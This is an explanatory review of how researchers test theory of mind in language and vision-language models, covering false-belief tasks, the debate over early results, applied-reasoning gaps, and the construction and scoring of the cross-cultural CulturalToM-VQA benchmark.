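# Theory of Mind Across Cultures in Vision-Language Models: Which Mental-State Skills They Handle and Which They Fail

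## Background: mental-state inference and how models are tested on it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people feel, want, intend, know and believe, and to use that understanding to predict or judge what they do. The term comes from a 1978 article in which the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. People rely on it constantly. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who remarks, beside a closed window, that the room is a bit hot. Most listeners understand that the friend would like the window open, although the friend mentioned only the temperature.

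Since 2023, researchers have given AI systems the same kind of problem, at first in text and later with pictures. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Researchers now test whether these models can tell what the people in a picture feel, want and believe, in settings from many cultures. They usually find that models do well on feelings that show on a face and worse on beliefs that do not show. It is less clear how much of that gap comes from the models and how much from how the tests were designed.

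### The false-belief task

The best-known test of theory of mind goes back to a 1983 study of children by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In the version that most people know, the Sally–Anne test of 1985, the experimenter acts out a short scene with two dolls:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box.
3. Sally comes back.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

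The right answer is the basket, because Sally will act on a false belief, one that the viewer knows is wrong. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored Sally's view. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed, while children under four mostly fail. In a related task, called unexpected contents, the child learns that a crayon box holds sweets, then says what a newcomer will think is in it.

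Both tasks work because respondents who answer from their own knowledge get the answer wrong. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two conditions for a valid test: the other person's mental state must differ from the respondent's own, and the respondent must not be able to succeed through a simpler process. The second condition is hard to guarantee for a model trained on a large part of the internet, including many retellings of the Sally and Anne story.

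### Five skills and one photograph

False belief is one part of theory of mind, and benchmarks (standard sets of questions with fixed answers) divide the rest differently. *CoMMET* (2026), a test with pictures, covers seven kinds of mental state plus moral reasoning, while other benchmarks use six categories. Five skills cover most of the questions in the picture tests.

In a hypothetical photograph of a Chinese funeral, a widow sits in tears beside the coffin. A man holds out a white envelope to her with both hands. A young guest in a bright red jacket stands near the door, and a small girl is half hidden behind a pillar.

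| Skill | What it takes | A question about the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Telling what someone feels | How does the widow feel? |
| Intention | Telling what someone is trying to do | Why is the man holding out the envelope? |
| False belief | Telling what someone wrongly takes to be true | The widow's son went outside while the envelope was still on the side table. Where does he think it is now? |
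| Social norms | Telling whether an act breaks a rule that the people present share | Is anyone dressed in a way that could offend the family? |
| Perspective | Telling what each person can see or know from where they are | Can the girl see the envelope? |

The widow's tears are enough to answer the first question, but nothing in the photograph shows what her son believes. This is roughly the difference between what researchers call explicit and implicit inference. The second and fourth questions require knowledge of local customs. White envelopes at such funerals hold money for the bereaved, and red is a colour for celebrations. A viewer who knows neither custom may take the man for a messenger and see nothing wrong with the jacket.

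### From a picture to an answer

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters that the software converts into numbers. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and builds an answer by repeating that step. To add pictures, developers need to convert each image into a form that can go in the same sequence as the text.

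*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes three components of a vision-language model. A vision encoder typically cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers for each one. A projector converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the resulting visual tokens and the words of the question as a single sequence. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, which it averages down to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide, which can be large enough to contain a whole face at the back of a group photograph.

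This design doesn't force the model to use the picture. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common recipe in which developers start from a finished language model and train it further on pairs of images and text. The model keeps what it learned from text about funerals and widows. It will still produce an answer without the visual tokens, because the question is ordinary text. For the first question in the table, the word "widow" already makes grief the most likely option. The wording of the false-belief question reveals even more, because it includes the right answer, the side table. Researchers can check for this with an image-blind test, which asks the same questions without the picture.

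### Reading a score

Most picture tests are multiple choice. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right on average, so a score is meaningful only relative to this chance level. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (4*s* − 1)/3. A score of 60% therefore corresponds to a *k* of about 47%. This estimate is too high if some wrong options are easy to rule out, because the model's guesses will then be right more than one time in four.

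Human accuracy sets the upper end of the scale. In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) gave a sample of 481 questions from CulturalToM-VQA, the main cross-cultural test, to three people, who averaged 98.2%. A model that scores 94% makes about three times as many errors as a person.

A human baseline also depends on who takes the test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models a text task in which the player steers characters and objects from room to room so that the characters end up with particular beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the human group, though its results varied more across settings than theirs did. The human group consisted of 40 online participants who had first passed two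 simple false-belief problems, which made it a stiffer standard than the general public.

Prompting also affects scores. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, often just by adding "Let's think step by step". Those steps become part of the text the model uses to compute its answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this without being asked. De Haan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude with reasoning switched on and off, using 14 false-belief questions with small twists. It earned 10 points out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. They interpret the gain as the model more reliably reaching answers it could already reach, not as a new kind of social reasoning. They also cite evidence that the written steps do not always match the process that produced the answer, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how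 the model reached it.

### The dispute over text models

The current debate began in February 2023, when the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski posted the first version of the paper now called *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Kosinski (2023) gave language models false-belief stories in plain text. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate", the correct answer. Kosinski suggested that this ability might have emerged as a by-product of language training, since stories are full of people with different beliefs, and keeping track of those beliefs would help a system predict the text. The paper left readers to conclude either that these models have theory of mind or that the tests psychologists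 had trusted for decades do not measure it.

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which kept the stories but changed a detail in each so that the false belief disappeared. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam thought it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the misleading label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he would think it was still in the basket. An accidental double space in one prompt was enough to change the most likely answer.

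Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. A machine that correctly answers a hundred small multiplication problems but fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even if its average is high. On this view the dilemma is false, because a test can be valid for people, whose minds we already know a good deal about, and still give misleading results for a machine.

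Kosinski rebuilt the test in response to criticism. The later version has 40 tasks, each with eight scenarios: the false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true (she looks inside, the label is right, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains), and the same four with the two items swapped. Each scenario has two prompts, and a model must get all 16 right to solve the task. A model choosing at random between the two words would do this about once in 65,000 attempts. Under this stricter scoring, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, far fewer than before. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds, and that result is hard to attribute to guessing or to a habit of repeating the label.

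In 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B a wider battery of written tests and compared them with people, 1,907 in all across their studies. People and models all performed at ceiling on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people on irony and hints but worse on faux pas, stories in which someone says a hurtful thing without knowing it. In one, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it could not tell from the story. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right. LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect faux pas score may overstate its ability, because it seems to have come from a tendency to say that the speaker did not know, whatever the story.

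In the same study, Strachan and colleagues also tried Ullman-style alterations on 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as before, but the people also failed on half of the alterations, which the critics had assumed would give humans no trouble. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated the transparent-bag failures by changing the story a little at a time. Models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This is a real failure, but arguably more in reasoning about containers and sight than about beliefs.

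Part of the disagreement is over what "having theory of mind" means. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish giving the answers people give from reaching them by the same kind of computation. Both sides can be right, because most of the favourable evidence concerns answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from attempts to test the computation. The distinction does not settle whether a simpler mechanism explains the successes. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for researchers to test for associative learning before crediting models with anything more.

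Newer models avoid most of the original failures. De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations, in case the published ones were in the training data, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four passed the basic Sally–Anne stories and most of the altered ones, but they did poorly on two alterations. In one, the containers are transparent, and in the other, the object is on a container instead of in it. In both cases, a person who returns to the room would see at once where the object is. GPT-5 earned half marks on the transparent containers, and every other score on the two alterations was zero. De Haan and colleagues suspect that these changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the scene.

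### Pictures, and cultures beyond the West

A vision-language model receives the scene itself, which is one reason to test it with images. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) traces how the tests moved from static false-belief stories to nested beliefs and conversations, and then to scenes with pictures or video. So far, models' results are not consistent across tasks. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models two classic psychology tasks, one about what another person can see and one about the intentions that people read into moving triangles. No model came closest to typical adults on both. The model that was most adult-like on the triangles task was childlike on the seeing task, a difference that a single theory-of-mind score would hide.

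Tests of theory of mind began to address culture even later. Al Nazi and colleagues observe that picture tests of theory of mind had mostly shown Western everyday life, with indoor settings and familiar objects, while tests of cultural knowledge required models to name a ritual or a dish but not to infer the mental states of the people in the picture. Their example of what both kinds of test miss is eye contact. A young person who looks steadily at an elder during a conversation shows confidence and respect in many Western settings, but disrespect in many East Asian, Indigenous and Middle Eastern ones. A competent observer would therefore infer different intentions from the same image, depending on the cultural setting.

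## What "explicit", "implicit" and "cross-cultural" mean in these tests

Al Nazi and colleagues would class the question "Where does Sally think her marble is?" as an implicit task, because a belief does not show on anyone's face. Developmental psychologists would call it explicit, because the experimenter asks outright and the child answers in words. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, would also call it explicit, but because the tester asks for the belief itself rather than for a prediction or judgment that depends on it.

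A claim that models are weak at "implicit" theory of mind is ambiguous, and each possible meaning needs separate evidence. It might mean that models struggle with mental states that people do not outwardly show, that they lose track of such states unless asked about them, or that they can name a state but fail to use it.

We can extend the funeral scene to separate them. Suppose two more photographs follow after the man hands over the white envelope. In the first, the widow's son puts the envelope in a drawer. In the second, he has left the room and his mother is moving it to her handbag.

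| Contrast | What the tester asks for | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible or hidden state | Where does the son think the envelope is? | In the drawer |
| Prompted or unprompted tracking | Continue the story from the moment the son comes back for the envelope. | He goes to the drawer first |
| Naming or using a state | The son came back for the envelope and went to the drawer. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

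A model could correctly answer the question about the son's belief and still write a story in which he goes straight to the handbag. It could also call his trip to the drawer unreasonable because the envelope was not there. Conversely, a model that tends to send characters back to where they left things could write a good story without working out what the son believes.

### Visible and hidden states

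In CulturalToM-VQA, the explicit side is mainly what Al Nazi and colleagues call mental state attribution, which means reading basic emotions and desires from faces, posture and actions. Their main example of the implicit side is false belief. The boundary is blurry because an intention can be partly visible. For example, anyone can see that the man is giving the widow an envelope, but not that it holds money.

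A single photograph cannot show that the son missed the move, so the question writer has to say so in the text. Al Nazi and colleagues say that their false-belief questions use the image to show the real situation and the text to specify what the person doesn't know. A model could therefore score low because it reasons poorly about beliefs or because it has trouble combining text with an image. Al Nazi and colleagues also caution that their categories overlap, since a false-belief question may also require reading an emotion or taking someone's viewpoint.

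### Tracking a belief without being asked

Psychologists use "implicit" for tracking someone's belief without being asked about it, which multiple-choice tests do not measure. Young children who fail the Sally–Anne test may still keep track of Sally's belief but answer wrongly because the question itself is hard for them.

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, removed the question. They showed 56 infants an actor who hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. In one condition, the toy then moved to a yellow box while a closed door blocked the actor's view. She came back and reached into one of the boxes, and the researchers timed how long the infants looked. The method, called violation of expectation, assumes that infants look longer at events they did not expect. Infants in this condition looked longer when the actor reached into the yellow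 box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green one. Three other conditions varied what she had seen, to check that the infants did not simply expect her to find the toy or repeat her last reach.

At least two explanations of this don't require infants to have any idea of belief. They might have learned a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them. Or they might have understood only that the actor was ignorant, and expected an ignorant person to look in the wrong place.

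Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, designed a test to rule out the second explanation. Children of about 25 months watched a video in which a puppet bear put a ball in one of two boxes, each below a window. An actor watched the bear, then turned away when a phone rang. While she wasn't looking, the bear removed the ball from the scene. She turned back, and a light and a chime signalled that she was about to reach through one of the windows. An eye tracker recorded where the children looked before she moved. Neither box held the ball, so a child who understood only that the actor didn't know where it was had no reason to favour either one. Of 20 children, 17 looked first at the window above the box where she should have thought the ball was. Southgate and colleagues acknowledged that the rule about where people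 last saw things could still explain this result.

Other laboratories then had trouble replicating this result. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts, one with 48 children aged two to three and one with 78 aged 25 months. The most informative attempt is *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), because Southgate and Csibra took part in it. The team tested 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest with the original videos. After exclusions, 22 of 49 looked first to the correct side, which is about chance.

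The practice trials suggest why. In the second one, the actor had seen everything and the ball was still in its box, so a child could predict her reach without thinking about a false belief. Only 49 of the 90 children with usable data looked to the right place in advance. If children are not predicting the actor's movements, their eye movements cannot show what they think she believes. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method cannot measure false-belief understanding in two-year-olds, not that two-year-olds lack it.

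ManyBabies 2, a collaboration across many laboratories that includes Baillargeon, has not yet tested false belief. It started with the simpler question of whether people look differently when an actor knows where something is than when the actor does not. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 703 adults did. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions.

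Most of these failures involve anticipatory looking, so they are less directly relevant to Onishi and Baillargeon's looking times. However, Kampis and colleagues note that some replications using other non-verbal methods have failed too. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) raise the remaining question in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, which is whether the effect does not exist or exists but is difficult to measure. By contrast, decades of research have confirmed the results of the spoken tests, according to *Actions do not speak louder than words*.

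In 2009, before most of the failed replications, Apperly and Butterfill made an influential attempt to reconcile the early successes with the late ones. In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, they proposed that people have one system that is fast and undemanding but inflexible, and another that is flexible but slow and effortful. The first would be present in infancy and remain in use throughout life. It would track belief-like states well enough to anticipate where a person will reach, without the full concept of a belief.

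Apperly and Butterfill modelled their account on research about number. Infants of 14 months who see one, two or three objects go into a box tend to reach in about the right number of times, but after seeing four they tend to search only once. Adults show a similar limit of three or four items when they have no chance to count. People can exceed this limit by counting, which takes years to learn. Apperly and Butterfill call this kind of limit a signature limit, and argue that researchers could identify the fast belief system by finding its limits. The failed replications weaken the infant evidence for this account, but they affect the rest of the argument less, since it also draws on work with adults and other animals.

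On the two-systems account, an answer to a direct question is evidence only about the flexible system. A good score on false-belief questions would therefore not show that a model or a person keeps track of beliefs when nobody mentions them.

### Naming a belief and using it

The contrast that Gu and colleagues introduced to AI testing is easier to measure. In their best-known example, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. They ask whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The last two are applied questions because the answers depend on Mary's ignorance of the mould, which the questions don't mention.

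SimpleToM contains 1,147 two-sentence stories of this kind, about situations such as second-hand sales, locked phones and hidden kitchen practices. Language models drafted 3,600, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers accepted. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so a model has to work out for itself that nobody can look inside a closed can. Each question has two possible answers, which puts chance at 50%. These are the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, as percentages:

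| Model | Knows what the person knows | Predicts the act | Judges the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Mary's ignorance is a hidden state, so if "implicit" means hidden rather than visible, the first column already measures implicit inference, and these models are nearly perfect at it. At least in short written stories, a mental state isn't hard to infer just because it is hidden.

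Many of the judgment scores are far below chance. GPT-4o scored 15%, so it was regularly choosing the answer that would be correct if Mary knew what the reader knows. In Gu and colleagues' example of this error, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o answered that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the snake was dangerous. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

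The size of the gap is less certain, because in every SimpleToM story the person is unaware. The right answer to the knowledge question is always no, so a model that always answered no would score 100%. A similar bias seems to have helped LLaMA2-70B on faux pas stories. SimpleToM lacks matched stories in which the person does know, like the controls Kosinski added to the false-belief test, so some of the near-perfect scores may be too high. The word "reasonable" is also open to interpretation, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad outcome even for someone who could not have known. Gu and colleagues report that people answered more consistently across the three questions, which suggests that wording does not explain the whole gap.

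Reminding each model of its own answer to the knowledge question before asking an applied one raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting acts from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less. The models had the relevant fact and could mostly use it once reminded. This is close to what psychologists mean by failing to track a belief unprompted, although the reminder also hints that the belief matters. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o judged only 42.2% of the acts correctly.

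*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) later reran the test on three small open models from 2024 and 2025 and also found the gap. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on knowledge and 28.9% on predicting actions, which rose to 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had recorded 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model on the same questions. The difference may come from scoring, since Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, while Gu and colleagues had the model generate an answer.

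Saxena and colleagues ask whether models are unable to infer an action from a belief, or are able to but fail to use that ability. The improvements suggest that at least some of the errors come from failing to use it. But help that improves answers to one kind of applied question can worsen answers to another. Showing Llama a solved question about the same kind of situation raised its accuracy at predicting actions to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging them from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap also varies by test. It never exceeded 8.5 points on OpenToM, a set of longer stories, and one model did better on the applied questions in a test of how beliefs change over time.

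Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models have not improved steadily, since o1-preview, from September 2024, predicted actions much better than GPT-5, which came out almost a year later. Researchers have found the gap in other text tests, sometimes under different names. *DialToM* (2026) calls the two sides literal and functional theory of mind.

### Which contrasts the picture tests cover

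CulturalToM-VQA mainly measures the difference between visible and hidden mental states, and only partly tests whether a model can use a belief. Its questions about broken social norms test this by requiring the model to judge an act in light of what the people involved know. But no matched question checks whether the model can identify that knowledge. A model that gets a norm question wrong may have missed the belief or the custom, or it may have known both and failed to connect them.

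Like other multiple-choice tests, CulturalToM-VQA doesn't measure whether a model tracks beliefs unprompted, because listing four possible beliefs in a question already signals that a belief matters. A better test would show the model the funeral photographs, ask it to continue the story, and count how often the son goes to the drawer. The infant studies suggest that testers would first need to check that the model sends people to the right place when nobody is mistaken. If it doesn't, the son going to the wrong place reveals little about whether the model tracks beliefs.

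### Three kinds of cross-cultural test

"Cross-cultural" is also ambiguous. A tester can ask the same question about pictures from many places, ask questions that require local knowledge, or keep the picture the same and let the right answer vary with the culture. A teenager who looks at the floor while his grandmother talks to him is a hard case for all three designs.

In the eye-contact example from Al Nazi and colleagues, the teenager's lowered gaze would signal deference in some cultures, while a viewer who expects steady eye contact might see shame or boredom. The claim about deference is plausible, but they support it with a 2006 study, *Cultural display rules drive eye gaze during thinking*, whose title concerns where people look while they think, not how they behave towards elders. It is safer to treat the example as an illustration than as an established finding.

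In one kind of cross-cultural test, the tester asks the same question about pictures from several places. For example, the tester might collect similar family scenes from Canada, Korea and Jordan, ask how the teenager feels, and compare accuracy by country. This is a good way to find out whether a model reads people equally well in unfamiliar clothes and rooms, but only if the same cue supports the same answer everywhere. If the answer key lists "ashamed" for all the pictures, a model that answers "respectful" for the Korean one loses a point for what may be the better reading. The lower Korean score would then look like a weakness in the model even though the answer key caused it.

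**Questions that need local knowledge.** A tester might ask what a lowered gaze towards a grandparent usually conveys in this community. There is one right answer, and a model that has learned the custom can give it without detecting where the teenager is looking or inferring what he in particular is thinking. Many cultural questions about pictures don't involve anyone's mental state. One question in CVQA, a collection that supplied some of the CulturalToM-VQA photographs, requires naming a Philippine rice cake.

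In the **same-picture test with a culture-specific answer key**, the tester shows one photograph twice, says that the family in it lives in one community and then in another, and scores each answer against the judgments of people from that community. Of the three designs, this is the only one that isolates whether a model changes its reading when only the culture changes. It is also the hardest to build. The furniture may contradict the stated setting, and if people in a community split 60 to 40, a key with one correct option hides the disagreement. A model could also pass by reacting to the community's name and ignoring the photograph.

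A useful check would add a photograph in which the usual reading is probably wrong, such as one with a broken vase at the teenager's feet. Suppose that in his community nine lowered gazes in ten express deference and one expresses shame, and that a broken vase is 20 times as likely to be in the picture when the teenager is ashamed as when he is being deferential. The vase then raises the odds of shame against deference from 1:9 to 20:9, making shame the better answer, with a probability of about 69%. A sensible observer starts with the custom but revises that reading to fit the scene. A model that always answers "deference" for this community is applying the custom without reasoning about the teenager's state of mind.

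CulturalToM-VQA combines the first two designs. Each question has one correct answer, all the questions are in English, and the regional comparison uses the country labels that came with the CVQA photographs.

### Countries, cultures and stereotypes

Country labels are popular because image collections already have them, but they fit cultures badly. In the eye-contact example, "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern" each cover many countries, while Indigenous families in Canada share a country label with neighbours who may expect steady eye contact. A test that sorts pictures by country might assign the same answer to both groups.

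Small samples make the problem worse. CulturalToM-VQA has 83 photographs from CVQA, and Al Nazi and colleagues name nine countries when they compare regional scores, so each country has at most about nine photographs on average. A few photographs of weddings or street markets can therefore represent a whole country. Al Nazi and colleagues warn against treating a culture as uniform, since rituals, gestures and norms vary by region, group and situation.

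If the answer key always contains the typical answer for a country, a model can do well by applying stereotypes, and developers who train towards a higher score may reinforce those stereotypes. Leaving culture out wouldn't solve this, because the model would then probably fall back on the customs most common in its training data. With pictures of people who depart from the local custom, like the teenager with the vase, a model that relies on stereotypes would at least lose points.

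*Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that reviews 35 recent papers, argues that datasets for testing culture in pictures often reduce it to naming things. For the photograph of the rice cake, it lists seven kinds of question that a student of material culture might ask. CVQA covers two of them, what the thing is and when people sell it, but omits others, such as who usually makes or eats it and whether it has religious meaning.

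Yadav and colleagues' most useful point for theory of mind is that cultural insiders should, where possible, judge which answers are correct, and should also help decide what the questions are. Anthropologists call insiders' judgments about their own culture emic and outside observers' judgments etic. CulturalToM-VQA does not meet this standard. Its checkers had backgrounds in cultural studies and 40 hours of training on the cultures in the pictures, but Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key reflects agreement between those experts and the model that wrote the questions, not lived experience.

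Even careful outsiders may notice different things in a picture. Yadav and colleagues cite research in which East Asian viewers paid more attention to context and relationships, while Western viewers focused more on the main object. So one annotator might describe the teenager's face, and another the distance between him and his grandmother.

They also object that most tests treat culture as fixed. Customs change, so a model that describes how teenagers behave now could be marked wrong if the answer key is based on an older generation's etiquette. They propose including images from different periods and checking whether models detect the change.

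The paper has limits as a guide to testing. Yadav and colleagues ran no experiments and leave it to others to turn their proposals into benchmarks. They state that most current models recognise what a picture shows but rarely grasp its symbolic meaning, without measuring either. They again treat countries as cultures when they describe a circle made with thumb and forefinger as fine in "American culture" and deeply offensive in "Turkey or Brazil". Their subject is also what images mean to a community. An insider can explain what a lowered gaze usually means there, but finding out what a particular teenager feels still takes evidence about him.

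## CulturalToM-VQA: how the main cross-cultural test was built and what models scored

CulturalToM-VQA has 5,095 multiple-choice questions in English about 394 photographs. Al Nazi and colleagues released it in December 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026. In the revised version, the majority vote of three people scored 98.3%, and the best of ten models scored 93.9%. On false-belief questions, the models scored between 19% and 83%. This range is the main evidence that models identify visible feelings well across cultures but hidden beliefs poorly, though part of it comes from how the team built and ran the test.

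### Where the photographs come from

The photographs come from three existing collections. Annotators looked for scenes with readable mental states, visible relationships, a specific cultural setting, and feelings that show in faces or bodies.

| Collection | Contents | Photographs used | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindingEmo | Scenes of people in social settings, from the web | 221 | 2,847 |
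| CulturalVQA | Traditions, rituals, clothing, food and drink in 11 countries | 90 | 1,170 |
| CVQA | Everyday life and culture in 30 countries | 83 | 1,078 |

The question counts are inferred from the decimals of the published scores. For example, a score of 0.9573 on the CulturalVQA part fits 1,120 correct answers out of 1,170.

More than half of the test comes from FindingEmo. Its makers searched the web with random combinations of terms for emotions, social settings and kinds of people. This method produces varied scenes but does not sample countries systematically.

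Local people were much more involved in making CVQA. For *CVQA*, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) recruited contributors who spoke a local language fluently and knew the local culture, and about 89% of them had lived in the country for more than 16 years. They supplied photographs, preferably their own, and wrote questions about them. A second contributor from the same country and language group checked each question. Al Nazi and colleagues kept the photographs but replaced the questions, using the originals only as background material, so the new test draws on local knowledge indirectly.

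Romero and colleagues also asked contributors to anonymise the faces of people who were not public figures. This protects privacy but makes the images less suitable for testing emotion, because a viewer cannot read an expression on a blurred face. The annotators for CulturalToM-VQA were looking for expressive scenes, so they may have avoided most of these pictures or relied on posture instead.

### How GPT-4.1 wrote the questions

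OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the questions in two steps. It first received a photograph, its accompanying text and a short summary by a human expert. It used these to describe what the people seemed to feel, believe and want, and to list emotional, mental-state and cultural cues. It then received the photograph and the description, along with a request for one question on a particular task at a particular level of difficulty. It wrote the question, four options, the right answer and a brief explanation.

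CulturalToM-VQA has six tasks. The examples here use the funeral scene in which the widow moves the envelope from the drawer to her handbag while her son is out of the room.

| Task | Example | Levels | Questions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state attribution | How does the widow feel? | 1–2 | 788 |
| False belief | Where does the son think the envelope is? | 2–4 | 1,182 |
| Non-literal communication | A cousin tells the guest in red, "You're hard to miss." What does she mean? | 3–4 | 788 |
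| Social norm violations | Is anyone dressed in a way that could offend the family? | 3–4 | 788 |
| Perspective coordination | Who in the room can see the envelope? | 2–4 | 1,182 |
| Multi-agent reasoning | Does the widow realise that her son thinks the envelope is in the drawer? | 4 | 394 |

The difficulty levels range from Level 1, which requires only direct perception, to Level 4, which can require reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs. Six tasks at four levels make 24 combinations, but Al Nazi and colleagues considered only 13 of them meaningful. One question per meaningful combination for each of the 394 photographs gives a maximum of 13 × 394 = 5,122 questions.

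The instructions required GPT-4.1 to write wrong options that were near-misses, similar in length and tone to the right one, and questions that did not describe the picture or hint at the answer. At Levels 3 and 4, which make up nine of the 13 combinations, GPT-4.1 could also move the scenario to a comparable but less common cultural setting. A question attached to a Colombian photograph may therefore be about a custom from somewhere else.

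The same model, GPT-4.1, chose the description, the question and the right answer, so an early mistake, such as taking a tired mourner for a bored one, could end up in the answer key. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset reflects the limits of GPT-4.1's cultural knowledge and may carry Western-centred biases. They defend using GPT-4.1 by citing two studies in which GPT-4 worked well as an annotator. Judging by their titles, those studies were about finding spoken identifications and classifying the stance of posts on X, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 can interpret a ritual correctly.

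### How much human review removed

GPT-4.1 wrote 7,092 questions. Software checked the format of each one, two trained annotators then reviewed them, and two PhD researchers settled ambiguous cases. Afterward 5,095 questions remained, so review appears to have rejected 28% of them.

A rule, rather than individual review, seems to have removed most of the discarded questions. The starting total is exactly 18 × 394, so GPT-4.1 probably wrote 18 questions for each of the 394 photographs, five more than the 13 allowed combinations. Dropping those five per photograph would leave 5,122 questions, only 27 more than the final number. The other 27 don't look like individual rejections either. The CulturalVQA part has exactly 13 questions per photograph, the CVQA part is one question short, and the FindingEmo part is 26 short, as it would be if two whole photographs were dropped.

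This is an inference from the totals, and Al Nazi and colleagues do not report it. If it is right, review removed about 0.5% of the questions that fitted the design. The annotators may have rewritten faulty questions instead of deleting them, which the totals would not show.

A separate quality check gives some idea of how many faults remained. Two raters judged whether the answers to 533 questions were valid, and they agreed 92.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.62. Together, these figures imply that the raters would have agreed about 79% of the time by chance. If both raters used each category at similar rates, roughly 88% of their ratings fell in the most common category, presumably "valid", and 12% did not. Applied to the whole test, 12% is about 600 questions, far more than 27.

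The raters agreed less often, 76.7% of the time, on whether a question needs its picture. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute the moderate kappa values to nearly all the ratings being positive. That explanation fits the ratings of answer validity but not these, because the same calculation gives a chance agreement of only 39%, so no single rating can have made up much more than 60% of the total.

People scored 98% even though many of the test's answers were doubtful, probably because answering the questions and judging the answers are different tasks. Someone can pick the option the question writer had in mind while thinking the photograph doesn't really support it.

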